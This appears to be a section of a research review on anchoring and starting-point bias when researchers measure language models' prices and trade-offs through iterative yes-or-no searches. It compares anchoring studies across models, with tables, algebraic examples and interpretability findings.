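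When the model's answers are noisy, the pull becomes visible but does little harm. Suppose the odds that the model accepts an offer are (100 / offer)², so that it accepts $100 half the time and $200 one time in five. With w = 0.3, the exponent shrinks from 2 to 1.4, and the model accepts $200 about 27% of the time. It still accepts $100 exactly half the time, so a curve fitted to many independent answers would be flatter but would cross one half in the same place. The pull would do more harm to a bisection, because extra mistakes near the indifference point can make it discard the wrong half of the range.

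When a question asks the model to name a price, the shift does not cancel, because the model states its shifted threshold without comparing it with an offer. If the prompt mentions $10,000 and then asks for the most the model would pay, the model answers $398. If the prompt mentions $10, it answers $50. The same weight on the anchor that leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged therefore changes stated prices by a factor of 7.9, so large anchoring effects in stated numbers do not imply equally large effects in searches made up of yes-or-no choices.

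Frykblom and Shogren (2000), in *An Experimental Testing of Anchoring Effects in Discrete Choice Questions*, compared open questions with yes-or-no questions in a laboratory where people committed real money. They could not reject the hypothesis that both formats produced the same valuations, and they suggested that problems with yes-or-no surveys come from how researchers frame them. The result fits the algebra, since an open question without a number and a set of yes-or-no choices should both give the unbiased value. However, failing to find a difference between the formats is only weak evidence that there is none.

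### Limited reach

Unlike the search described so far, a bisection in practice can only return amounts inside the range the researcher chose, and only those it can reach in a limited number of questions. Suppose two researchers each ask six questions of a model that has no bias and makes no mistakes. One searches between $0 and $20, so the first offer is $10. The other searches between $0 and $20,000, so the first offer is $10,000.

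| Question | Offer, $0 to $20 | Answer | Offer, $0 to $20,000 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | Accepts | $10,000.00 | Refuses |
| 2 | $15.00 | Accepts | $5,000.00 | Refuses |
| 3 | $17.50 | Accepts | $2,500.00 | Refuses |
| 4 | $18.75 | Accepts | $1,250.00 | Refuses |
| 5 | $19.38 | Accepts | $625.00 | Refuses |
| 6 | $19.69 | Accepts | $312.50 | Refuses |
| Estimate | $19.84 | | $156.25 | |

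Five halvings take the second search from $10,000 to $312.50, where it reaches its question limit. It cannot return $100, whether the researcher reports the last offer or, as here, the midpoint of the remaining range. Two more questions would have taken it below the indifference point, because the model would have refused $156.25 and accepted $78.13. The first search could not have reached the indifference point with any number of questions, because its offers never go above $20.

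These estimates have a logarithmic anchoring index of 0.30, the same as in the example with a lasting pull, although no anchor influenced the model. A researcher who mistook this for a lasting pull and applied the correction would conclude that the model's unbiased price was $27.

In each search, the model gave the same answer six times, so neither search found a point where the model's choice changes. The first showed only that the indifference point is above $19.69, and the second showed only that it is below $312.50.

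Some questions have a natural range of answers. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* used a six-question bisection to measure how people discount delayed rewards. Participants chose between, for example, €200 now and €400 in a month. Hardly anyone would turn down €400 now to receive €400 in a month, so the indifference point almost certainly lies between zero and the delayed amount. The property damage a model would accept to prevent an injury has no natural upper limit.

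A staircase can also move only so far in a given number of steps. With steps of $20, a staircase that starts at $10 passes $100 after five steps, while one that starts at $10,000 takes 495 steps to come down to $100. If each step halves or doubles the offer instead, the staircase that starts at $10,000 passes $100 after only seven steps.

### Always giving the same answer

If a model ignores the amounts, like the small models that kept choosing the first hotel room, the search goes as far as it can in one direction. In the two bisections above, a model that always accepts would end at $19.84 and $19,843.75, and one that always refuses would end at $0.16 and $156.25. In both cases, the results differ by exactly the ratio of the starting values. The anchoring index is therefore 1, which would normally mean the model had adopted the anchor completely, even though its choices don't depend on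 the amounts.

A single search may not reveal this bias. The model that always accepts gets the same $19.84 in the low search as the unbiased model, and the one that always refuses gets the same $156.25 in the high search. Only a wider range would distinguish them from the unbiased model, because the unbiased model would eventually change its answer.

A milder habit shifts the result without making it depend on the starting value. Suppose a tendency to say "yes" multiplies the odds of acceptance by four at every price. The price the model accepts half the time rises from $100 to $200, and a long enough search will tend to end near $200 whether it starts above or below that. The starting value determines the result only when the habit is strong enough to outweigh the effect of price across the whole range.

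In survey research, "yea-saying" means a general readiness to agree, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. One article listed by AMSE, an economics school in Marseille, concludes that uncertain respondents tend to accept whatever bid they hear. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*, fitted a model with both anchoring and yea-saying to a survey about air quality in Taiwan and found strong anchoring but no significant yea-saying. If respondents accept bids mainly when they are unsure, yea-saying would matter most near the indifference point, where most of a search's questions fall.

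In language models, the habit may concern an answer's label instead of its meaning. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, pairs of yes-or-no questions and found that varying which label stood for which answer changed several of the results. Kang also found that the model was nearly certain of its answers for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. A model can be this certain and still respond to the amount in a question, answering "yes" at $90 and "no" at $110 with equal certainty. But when a model is nearly certain, repeating a question can make an answer look well supported even though the label produced it.

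### Agreement with earlier answers

In a single conversation, the model sees its own earlier answers as well as the offers. Kang describes a simple rule for how those answers could affect later ones, in which the model repeats its previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers the new question afresh. Under this rule, the previous question shifts the chance of a yes by r times the difference between the two questions' usual rates of yes.

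In a search, repetition therefore has little effect while the offers are far from the indifference point, because the model would give consecutive offers the same answer anyway. It matters near that point, where the answer should change. With the noise assumed earlier, our model accepts $80 about 61% of the time and $160 about 28% of the time when it sees each offer alone. If r is 0.5 and the $160 offer comes right after the $80 offer, the model accepts $160 about 45% of the time.

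Repetition can also preserve an early mistake. Suppose a bisection covers $0 to $320, and the model accepts the first offer, $160, by chance. The search discards everything below $160, including the true indifference point. If each later question has a fresh context, the most likely sequence of answers is a refusal of every remaining offer, which ends the search at $162.50, the closest it can still get to the true point. If the model sees its first answer and keeps repeating it, the search ends at $317.50. A staircase can recover from the same mistake because it can move back below $160, but only once the model stops repeating its first answer.

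A tendency to repeat answers usually pushes the result away from the start, whereas an anchor pulls it closer. A model that has accepted $10, $20, $40 and $80 may keep accepting past $100, and one that has refused every offer from $10,000 down may keep refusing below $100, so the higher start gives the lower result. In a bisection, a tendency to switch answers would instead pull the result toward the start. After refusing $10,000, the model might accept $5,000, and the search would then stay between those two amounts.

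It is not obvious which tendency is more common in language models. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models with pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the effect on its second. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so only the inserted word could have caused a difference. On average, switching the word changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, the second smallest.

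The direction of the effect varied widely across models and system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation). A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for most pairs in all three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but in only 4 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer made a matching second answer more likely for 12% of pairs with a system prompt to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% with one to answer as a helpful assistant.

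Some of these opposite answers may be consistent. A model that has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby. Successive questions in a search differ only in the amount, so a consistent model has less reason to switch. Armstrong's figures don't measure how often models would switch there, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a model agrees with itself by default, or that a result under one system prompt will hold under another.

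Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the difference between these lists after a "Yes" and after a "No" pointed in a similar direction across topics. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In a few models, it also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, so the removal can affect more than the influence of the earlier answer.

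### Bias in long staircases

A search can be biased even when its starting value no longer affects the result. Steele-Feldman and Anderson (2013), in *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments*, showed this for choice titration, a kind of staircase that psychologists use mostly on animals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon chooses between a standard key, which always gives the same reward, and an adjusting key. It has to try both keys before it makes two free choices. The experimenter then makes the adjusting key's reward less attractive if the pigeon picked that key both times, and more attractive if it picked the standard key both times. The average value of the adjusting reward late in the experiment counts as the indifference point.

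Steele-Feldman and Anderson assumed a learner with no preference for either key. It turns each reward into a subjective value and remembers the last value it got from each key. It picks the key with the higher remembered value more often, but not always, and picks each key half the time when the values are equal. They calculated where the adjusting reward would settle in the long run.

With steps of a fixed size, the average is usually too high, for two reasons. First, the adjusting reward can be more likely to move back toward the indifference point from below than from above. Suppose the standard reward is 3 units, the step is 1 unit, and the animal chooses each key in proportion to its reward. When the adjusting reward is 2, the chance that it rises next is (3/5)², or 36%. When it is 4, the chance that it falls next is (4/7)², or 33%. Second, the adjusting reward can't fall below zero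 but has no upper limit. In this example, Steele-Feldman and Anderson's formula gives a long-run average of 3.26, almost 9% above the true value of 3.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the steps are percentages or fixed amounts. If each step raises or lowers the reward by 10%, one step in each direction leaves it at 99% of where it began. When researchers titrated the amount of a reward this way, simulations and experiments with rats both produced averages that were too low. Experiments with fixed steps mostly produced averages that were too high, as predicted, but a few produced averages that were too low, which the theory does not explain. Steele-Feldman and Anderson also simulated animals that average over many past rewards instead of remembering only the last one. This generally made the bias larger, because such animals react late when the reward changes.

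James Mazur, who popularised the procedure, noticed in 1984 that it gave biased results when both keys offered the same reward. He proposed measuring the bias in that case and dividing it out of later results. But in the simulations, the bias followed a different pattern when the rewards differed, so his correction would not have removed it.

How far this applies to a language model depends on the search. The assumption about memory fits well, even in fresh contexts, because each prompt states both options in full and the model doesn't have to learn what they are worth. In a single conversation, a model still influenced by earlier offers would resemble the animals with longer memories, though it reads about rewards rather than receiving them. The assumption about noise is more doubtful, because the bias disappears if choices are deterministic, and Kang's small model was nearly deterministic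 on most questions. However, those questions weren't offers close to an indifference point.

The simulations ran for hundreds of thousands of blocks, while searches on language models often ask fewer than 25 questions. After so few steps, a staircase is more likely to show the influence of its starting value than a long-run bias. The analysis doesn't cover bisection, because a bisection doesn't keep moving back and forth around the indifference point. For long staircases, the simplest precaution is to multiply and divide the offer by the same factor and average the results as logarithms. In theory, this removes both sources of bias if a model's choices depend on the ratio of the offer to the indifference point.

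Steele-Feldman and Anderson knew of no experiment that had checked, outside the titration, whether animals were really indifferent at the indifference point. A researcher can easily check this with a language model by putting the titration's final amount into a fresh context, asking the question many times, and seeing whether the model accepts about half the time.

### Telling the causes apart

Survey researchers could not run a second search on the same person without the first influencing it, so they had to look for starting-point bias by comparing respondents. They usually tested whether the set of bids a person received predicted their valuation. In simulations, Veronesi and colleagues found that this test often missed real starting-point bias. It also gave false positives when the researcher had assumed the wrong distribution of valuations.

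A language model can repeat the same search from several starting values without remembering earlier runs. If the results differ, asking each question in a fresh context, widening the range while allowing more questions, and swapping the order of the options can help to find out why. Widening a bisection's range normally also moves its first offer, because that offer is the midpoint. To change only one thing at a time, the researcher has to set the first offer separately.

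| Cause | Fresh context for each question | Wider range and more questions | Swapped options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting pull from the first offer | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Pull towards the current offer | Remains, but can't reverse a noise-free choice | Remains | Remains |
| Limited reach | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Always giving the same answer | Remains | Remains, and the result moves with the range | A habit of choosing the first option sends the search to the opposite end; a habit of accepting remains |
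| Agreement with earlier answers | Disappears, but a bisection can't recover a half it has wrongly discarded | Remains | Weakens if the model repeats a position and the order varies between steps; remains if it repeats the choice itself |

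## How strongly anchors move numerical estimates across models

Researchers have mostly measured how far anchors move models' answers by using factual questions. These have correct answers, so researchers can check how accurate a model is without the anchor. The effects range from none to almost complete adoption of the anchor. They differ a great deal between models, but the same model can also fall at either end of the range, depending on its confidence in its own answer.

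### The two-step test and the slot machine

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* makes the widest comparison of models and introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated candidate questions from a few human examples. Human annotators then chose among them, looked up the answers and tried to keep only questions that common models could not answer from memory.

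Sixty of the questions use a two-step test. The model first says whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number in the same conversation. In the other forty, the model makes no such comparison. It reads a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican, and the researchers compare its answers with those it gives without that sentence.

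Most models answered each two-step question 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give for people. A slot-machine question counted if the answers with and without the sentence differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

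| Model | Mean index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, slot machine | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
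| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The larger models were anchored less often, and the two reasoning models least of all. But the reasoning models are also much larger than most of the others, so their lower rates could be due to reasoning, size or both. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, came within six percentage points of both reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the candidate questions, which makes its score harder to interpret.

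The researchers conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as strongly as people. That holds for six of the eleven, but not for GPT-4o or either reasoning model. The figure for the smallest model is also uncertain. Its three percentages are consistent with 23 anchored questions out of only 38 that produced enough usable answers, and two of those 38 were two-step questions.

Another weakness of the slot-machine criterion is that random variation between runs adds to the result, because the criterion measures the absolute difference between answers with and without the sentence. A model with erratic answers can easily pass the 20% threshold, and then needs only a small but consistent shift to count as anchored. This probably inflates the rates for the smallest models. The columns also can't be compared directly, because the two criteria differ too much. Qwen3's 33.3% and 5.0% suggest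 that it follows a number more readily when the question refers to it, but they don't show by how much.

### Varying a famous question

Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations appears in many books and articles, so a model may give a higher answer after an anchor of 65 than after 10 because it learned that result in training. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore uses the original question only to check the method and excludes it from the comparison of models. The other prompts are about Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking or EU countries. Some keep the anchors 10 and 65, and others use new pairs from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. The anchors in each pair are 55 points apart, so the shifts are comparable.

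The study also reads the model's probabilities directly instead of collecting answers. For each prompt, it calculates the probability the model gives each answer from 0% to 100%, rescales these 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the average answer weighted by probability. This method can detect a shift too small to change the model's most likely answer, and it has no sampling noise.

The study covered six small open models: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, GPT-2, Falcon-RW-1B and GPT-Neo-125M. The high anchor usually raised the average, but the size of the increase varied substantially between models. The 101 probabilities from one prompt are not independent observations, so they are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, and the study treats its significance tests only as diagnostics.

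A second analysis measures how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer. It divides the prompt into four parts: the scene with a roulette wheel, the comparison, the request for a best guess, and the anchor itself. It then scores the answers under all 16 combinations of these parts, including the one with none of them. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination that lacks it.

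Models whose estimates rose after the high anchor often did not show a larger contribution from that anchor. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B ranked highest on a score that combines both kinds of evidence. The shift in the average answer is the more direct evidence of anchoring, because measuring contribution means removing parts of the prompt. This can leave broken sentences, such as a comparison with no number in it, and a model's reaction to those may be poor evidence of how it reads the full prompt.

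### When following the number is reasonable

An estimate that moves towards an anchor is not necessarily a mistake. A model might take the 2,500 in a question about fjords as a hint, so the information effect that Boyle and colleagues suspected in bidding games could also explain part of the two-step results.

The objection is strongest where the model has no other information, as with the invented quantities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. There, gpt-oss-120B almost repeated the anchors, though it ignored them on familiar facts. The researchers called this behaviour mechanical in earlier drafts, but now give equal weight to the possibility that the model is rationally using the only information in the prompt. Either way, the model differs from people, who rely partly on an anchor when they know part of the answer. Telling the model it was being tested for anchoring did not weaken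 the effect on invented quantities, and if anything strengthened it slightly.

Valuations may be more like the invented quantities than the familiar facts. A model has no stored answer for how much property damage is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and it could reasonably take a number in the prompt as a sign of what the questioner has in mind. A researcher who wants the model's own valuation would still have to treat the resulting shift as a distortion.

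Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by making the number obviously irrelevant, as with the slot machine. They can also keep the number the same and vary its stated source, which shows whether the source affects the model's estimate. Jhang did this with 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, using anchors of 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The other attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

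A model that gives more weight to reliable sources should have a higher anchoring index in the second version. But the "reliable" numbers are also wrong, so neither version should shift the estimates of a model that can already answer accurately. A small difference between the two versions could therefore mean that the model weights all sources equally or that it can answer accurately without an anchor.

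A high index is easier to interpret for the random number, because the prompt described it as random to both models and they had no good reason to follow it. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that ran without reasoning, had an average logarithmic index of 0.946. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the index was 0.039, or a difference of about 3%.

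These anchors were also plausible answers, since neither was far from the truth. A model might reject a random number that would make an absurd estimate but still adopt one that looks about right. According to Jhang, the closest precedent for the design is AnchorBench, which Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. That benchmark separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them through several pathways in the prompt. Plausibility is easy to confuse with relevance, but a number from a slot machine can be irrelevant and still be a plausible age or weight.

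### Confidence and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, separated knowledge from confidence and found that a model's resistance to anchors depended on its confidence, although the results for gpt-oss-120B might suggest that knowing the right answer protects a model. They took 50 questions from a collection of earlier anchoring experiments on people. One question is how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, preceded by a sentence in which a slot machine stops on 64 or 79. For each question, they calculated the probabilities that a model gave to nine possible answers, with and without the anchor.

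They measured the model's certainty and accuracy from its answers without an anchor. Certainty was the highest of the nine probabilities, and accuracy was based on how far the model's average answer was from the truth. Susceptibility was the share of probability that moved from some answers to others when the anchor appeared. For example, if the anchor moved 10 percentage points of probability from the answer 78 to the answer 79, susceptibility would be 0.10.

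When certainty was one standard deviation higher, susceptibility was 0.037 lower on average, or 0.052 lower in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Once certainty was taken into account, accuracy made no detectable difference. A model that was confidently wrong about Gandhi's age would therefore be about as susceptible to the slot machine's number as one that was confidently right. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

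Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor halves the odds of the model's preferred answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, it falls to 33%, but if it gave it 95%, it falls only to about 90%. The same change in odds moves the probability less when the model starts out nearly certain. Confidence is still useful for predicting how far the answers will move, but the study doesn't show that confident models process the anchor any differently.

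Owusu and Feldman tested three versions of each of two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen: a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the two base models combined, a model's certainty hardly predicted its susceptibility to anchors. Certainty was a much stronger predictor in the instruction-tuned and distilled versions.

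However, separate analyses of the two base models showed that Llama was also less affected by anchors when it was more certain, and that Qwen had a weaker tendency in the same direction. The researchers suggest that pooling the results hides this pattern because the two models express confidence on different scales. Further training seems to make confidence a more consistent guide to how susceptible a model is to anchors, but this does not mean that it makes models less susceptible.

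High anchors shifted more probability than low ones. Ariely and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when people priced an unpleasant noise, with most of the difference coming from the high anchor. If the asymmetry also held when models value things, starting a search too high would distort the result more than starting too low.

There are reasons to be careful with this finding. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors moved the average answer towards the anchor on 78% to 86% of questions, but low anchors did so on only 50% to 64%. Qwen's figure for low anchors was 50%, no better than chance, so they seem to have changed its answers without moving them in a consistent direction. The analysis also did not account for how far each anchor was from the model's original estimate. In the question about Gandhi's age at death, which was 78, the high anchor was one year off and the low anchor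 was 14 years off.

### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Each layer of a language model contains attention components, which carry information between parts of the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position. Researchers can use activation patching to look for the places in the model where an anchor has its effect. They run the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, copy the internal values at one place from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

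*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions on which the model had been anchored. In the two-step questions, the values at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the estimate, but only in layers before the middle of the model. The researchers therefore describe anchoring as shallow. They think the anchor affects the early processing of the words but does not shift the more abstract meaning that later layers work with.

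The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly influenced its estimate. This would mean that in a search within one conversation, the amounts offered matter more than the replies. However, ten questions and one model are too few to establish that, and Armstrong found that changing a model's earlier "Yes" to "No" often affected its next answer.

A later, larger study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, June 2026), turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, which always included the two anchors and the correct answer. A sentence about a slot machine gave either the low or the high anchor, and in the control prompt a string of Xs replaced the number.

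The table shows how far each anchor moved the model's average answer from the control, as a fraction of the range of options. The options run from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index.

| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Rough index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
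| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

The Qwen and Llama families differ more from each other than base models do from instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned Llama is an exception to the rule that high anchors move estimates more than low ones. Its index in the two-step test was 0.39, over four times as high as here, though the questions and calculation methods differed.

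To find the pathways responsible, Owusu and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its raw score for the anchor's letter, a difference that falls as the model shifts toward the anchor. Testing every connection between components by activation patching would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the result of each test. It multiplies the change in an internal value between the control and anchored prompts by the sensitivity of the score difference to that value. A connection therefore ranks high if the anchor changes it a lot and the change matters for the answer. The most reliable version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, because the sensitivity at a single point can be misleading.

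To test the ranking, the researchers kept the top-ranked connections at their values from the control prompt, set all other connections to their values from the anchored prompt, and measured how far the score returned to its unanchored level. This restored 92% to 97% of the difference, averaged over circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. When they ranked whole components instead of connections, the average was only 36% to 71%. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular routes through the model rather than on a few "biased" components.

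Those averages include very large circuits, and smaller circuits worked less consistently. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections restored 92% of the difference in the base Qwen model but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama.

Between 68% and 80% of the top 5% of connections ran from one attention component to another, compared with about 95% of connections in the whole network. Links between attention components and feed-forward networks were therefore much more common in the top 5% than chance would predict. In Llama, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, which agrees with the SynAnchors result for the same model. In Qwen, they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring doesn't depend mainly on early layers in every model.

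Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections within each model, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Circuits transferred less reliably between versions of a model. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections from the instruction-tuned Qwen restored 29% of the difference in the base version, while the base version's own top 5% restored 92%. Anyone who suppressed anchoring by altering a particular circuit would therefore have to check it again after further training. The experiment doesn't provide a practical way to suppress anchoring, because it uses internal values from the same prompt without the anchor, and a person who has that prompt can ask the question that way instead.

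Owusu and colleagues also varied the number of options. With nine options, both anchors moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer in the expected direction on 66% of questions. With two options, they did so on 2%, and the high anchor lowered the average answer by 42% of the range while the low anchor raised it by 11%. The same sentence can apparently move a model's answer towards a number in one format and away from it in another. Both options here were possible answers to a factual question, whereas a search made up of two-way choices asks the model to accept or refuse an offer, so the reversal may not occur there. But researchers can't assume that an anchoring index from open or many-option questions will predict what happens in a two-way choice.

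### Reasoning as a remedy

If an anchor acts mainly on early processing, more thinking before the answer might weaken its effect. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested this idea and several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of questions on which the models were anchored.

| Method | Llama, all questions | Qwen, all questions |
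|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge without the answer | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then rethinking | 24.7% | 40.8% |

One method makes the model write down how to approach the question before answering. In the two-step test, this cut the share of anchored questions from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But in the slot-machine test, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Reasoning this way seems to help a model question a suggested answer, but not ignore an irrelevant number. Another method, which changes how the model picks its words by comparing early layers with the final one, made Llama slightly worse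 and Qwen at most slightly better.

The researchers also found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the model was anchored. They take this as a sign that other information dilutes the anchor when reasoning works well. Alternatively, the model may both mention the anchor and follow it when it knows little about the subject, in which case changing the reasoning alone would not help. Neither the traces nor the comparison between models shows how the same reasoning model would answer the same questions with its reasoning switched off.

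### Evidence from newer models

Most of what researchers know about the causes of anchoring comes from small or old models. The circuit and confidence studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the six models in *Anchors in the Machine* are no larger and date from 2019 to early 2024. The most capable models in the SynAnchors comparison are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

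The most direct evidence on models from 2026 comes from Jhang, who tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average index for random anchors was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a planned significance test found no reliable effect in Claude. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini answered too many questions correctly in a preliminary round, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. Questions that reveal anchoring in an 8-billion-parameter model may be too easy for these models. Their resistance to anchors on such questions is weak evidence of how they would respond when they have no settled answer.

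*Value Leakage* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a task called Donation Bet. The model had to estimate quantities after the prompt named a threshold and made an answer on one side of it the good outcome. The paper reports strong anchoring even with reasoning set to high. When the good outcome required an answer below the threshold, a high threshold usually led to much higher answers than a low one.

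The threshold also determined which answers would do good, so this isn't a clean test of anchoring. A model that kept its answers just below the threshold would give higher answers when the threshold was higher, even without any anchoring. Still, the result shows that a recent model with extensive reasoning can give very different estimates of the same quantity depending on a number in the prompt.

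## Anchoring when the model states a price, a threshold or a trade-off

Anchors might affect a model's valuations more than its factual answers, because it has no stored valuation to rely on. The best evidence would come from running the same iterative search on a model's values from several starting points, but hardly anyone has done this.

### Direct tests

In Becquey and colleagues' search for a model's idea of justice, four models tended to come out more egalitarian when the search started at the egalitarian end. No other known paper, system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) or forum post varies the starting point of a bisection, staircase or titration over a model's values or its exchange rate between lives, though there may be others in less visible places.

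Becquey and colleagues' result is probably not ordinary anchoring, because their dilemmas describe harms to groups rather than values of p, so the model has no starting number to drift towards. Limited reach is also an unlikely cause, because the search stopped at a chosen tolerance rather than after a fixed number of questions. The first dilemmas may have influenced the later answers, as the researchers suggest. But if no single value of p fits the model's choices, the search could also end at different values simply because different starts lead to different dilemmas. The experiment shows that the starting point can affect the result, but not how large the effect would be in a search over dollars or lives.

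Tests are scarce partly because the best-known measurements of models' values don't use a search. *Utility Engineering* asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and combines the answers to many such pairs, so its exchange rates don't depend on a first offer. Cedro and colleagues fixed their offers in advance. These methods avoid starting-point bias, but they can't show how large it would be in a search.

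The five-group design that Sun and colleagues used on people would be easy to adapt to models. Each group could be a set of separate conversations, and the researcher could continue each search to the end instead of stopping after two proposals.

The remaining evidence is indirect. In most of it, the model names a number itself instead of accepting or refusing a series of offers, and the anchor often comes from someone whose wishes or knowledge the model might reasonably consider.

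### What a model would pay

In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) repeated Ariely and colleagues' social security experiment on 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They chose six products from Amazon's bestseller list, including coffee pods and a docking station, with an average list price of $53. The system prompt gave the model an invented social security number ending in 15 or 95. The user asked whether the model would buy the product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits, then asked for the most it would pay. In the control version, the model received no number and the first question mentioned no price. The researchers aimed for 100 answers from each model for each product and condition.

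Without an anchor, the models offered $46 on average. They offered $78 after the number ending in 95 and $31 after the one ending in 15. The anchoring index is 0.59 when calculated from means and 0.51 on the logarithmic scale. In dollars, the high anchor moved the average offer about twice as far as the low one did, partly because $95 is further from $46 than $15 is.

A few extreme answers may have distorted these averages, so medians would have been safer. For the docking station, which cost $50, the answers had a standard deviation of $207, so some must have been many times the list price. Four models produced errors with standard deviations between $144 and $265, compared with $13 to $21 for the other twelve.

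Wadi and Fredette also calculated the correlation between the last two digits and the stated price. It averaged 0.70 across the models, compared with 0.39 for the people in the original experiment. They conclude that models are more susceptible than people, but the comparison doesn't support this, because the models saw only two endings and their correlation mostly reflects how cleanly the two sets of answers separate. If a model always offered $50 after the lower number and $51 after the higher one, the correlation would be 1, even though the anchor moved the price by only a dollar. The people had many different endings and their own tastes, both of which affect the correlation.

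| Model | Correlation between digits and price |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.995 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.994 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (three products only) | 0.984 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o | 0.523 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.475 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.053 |

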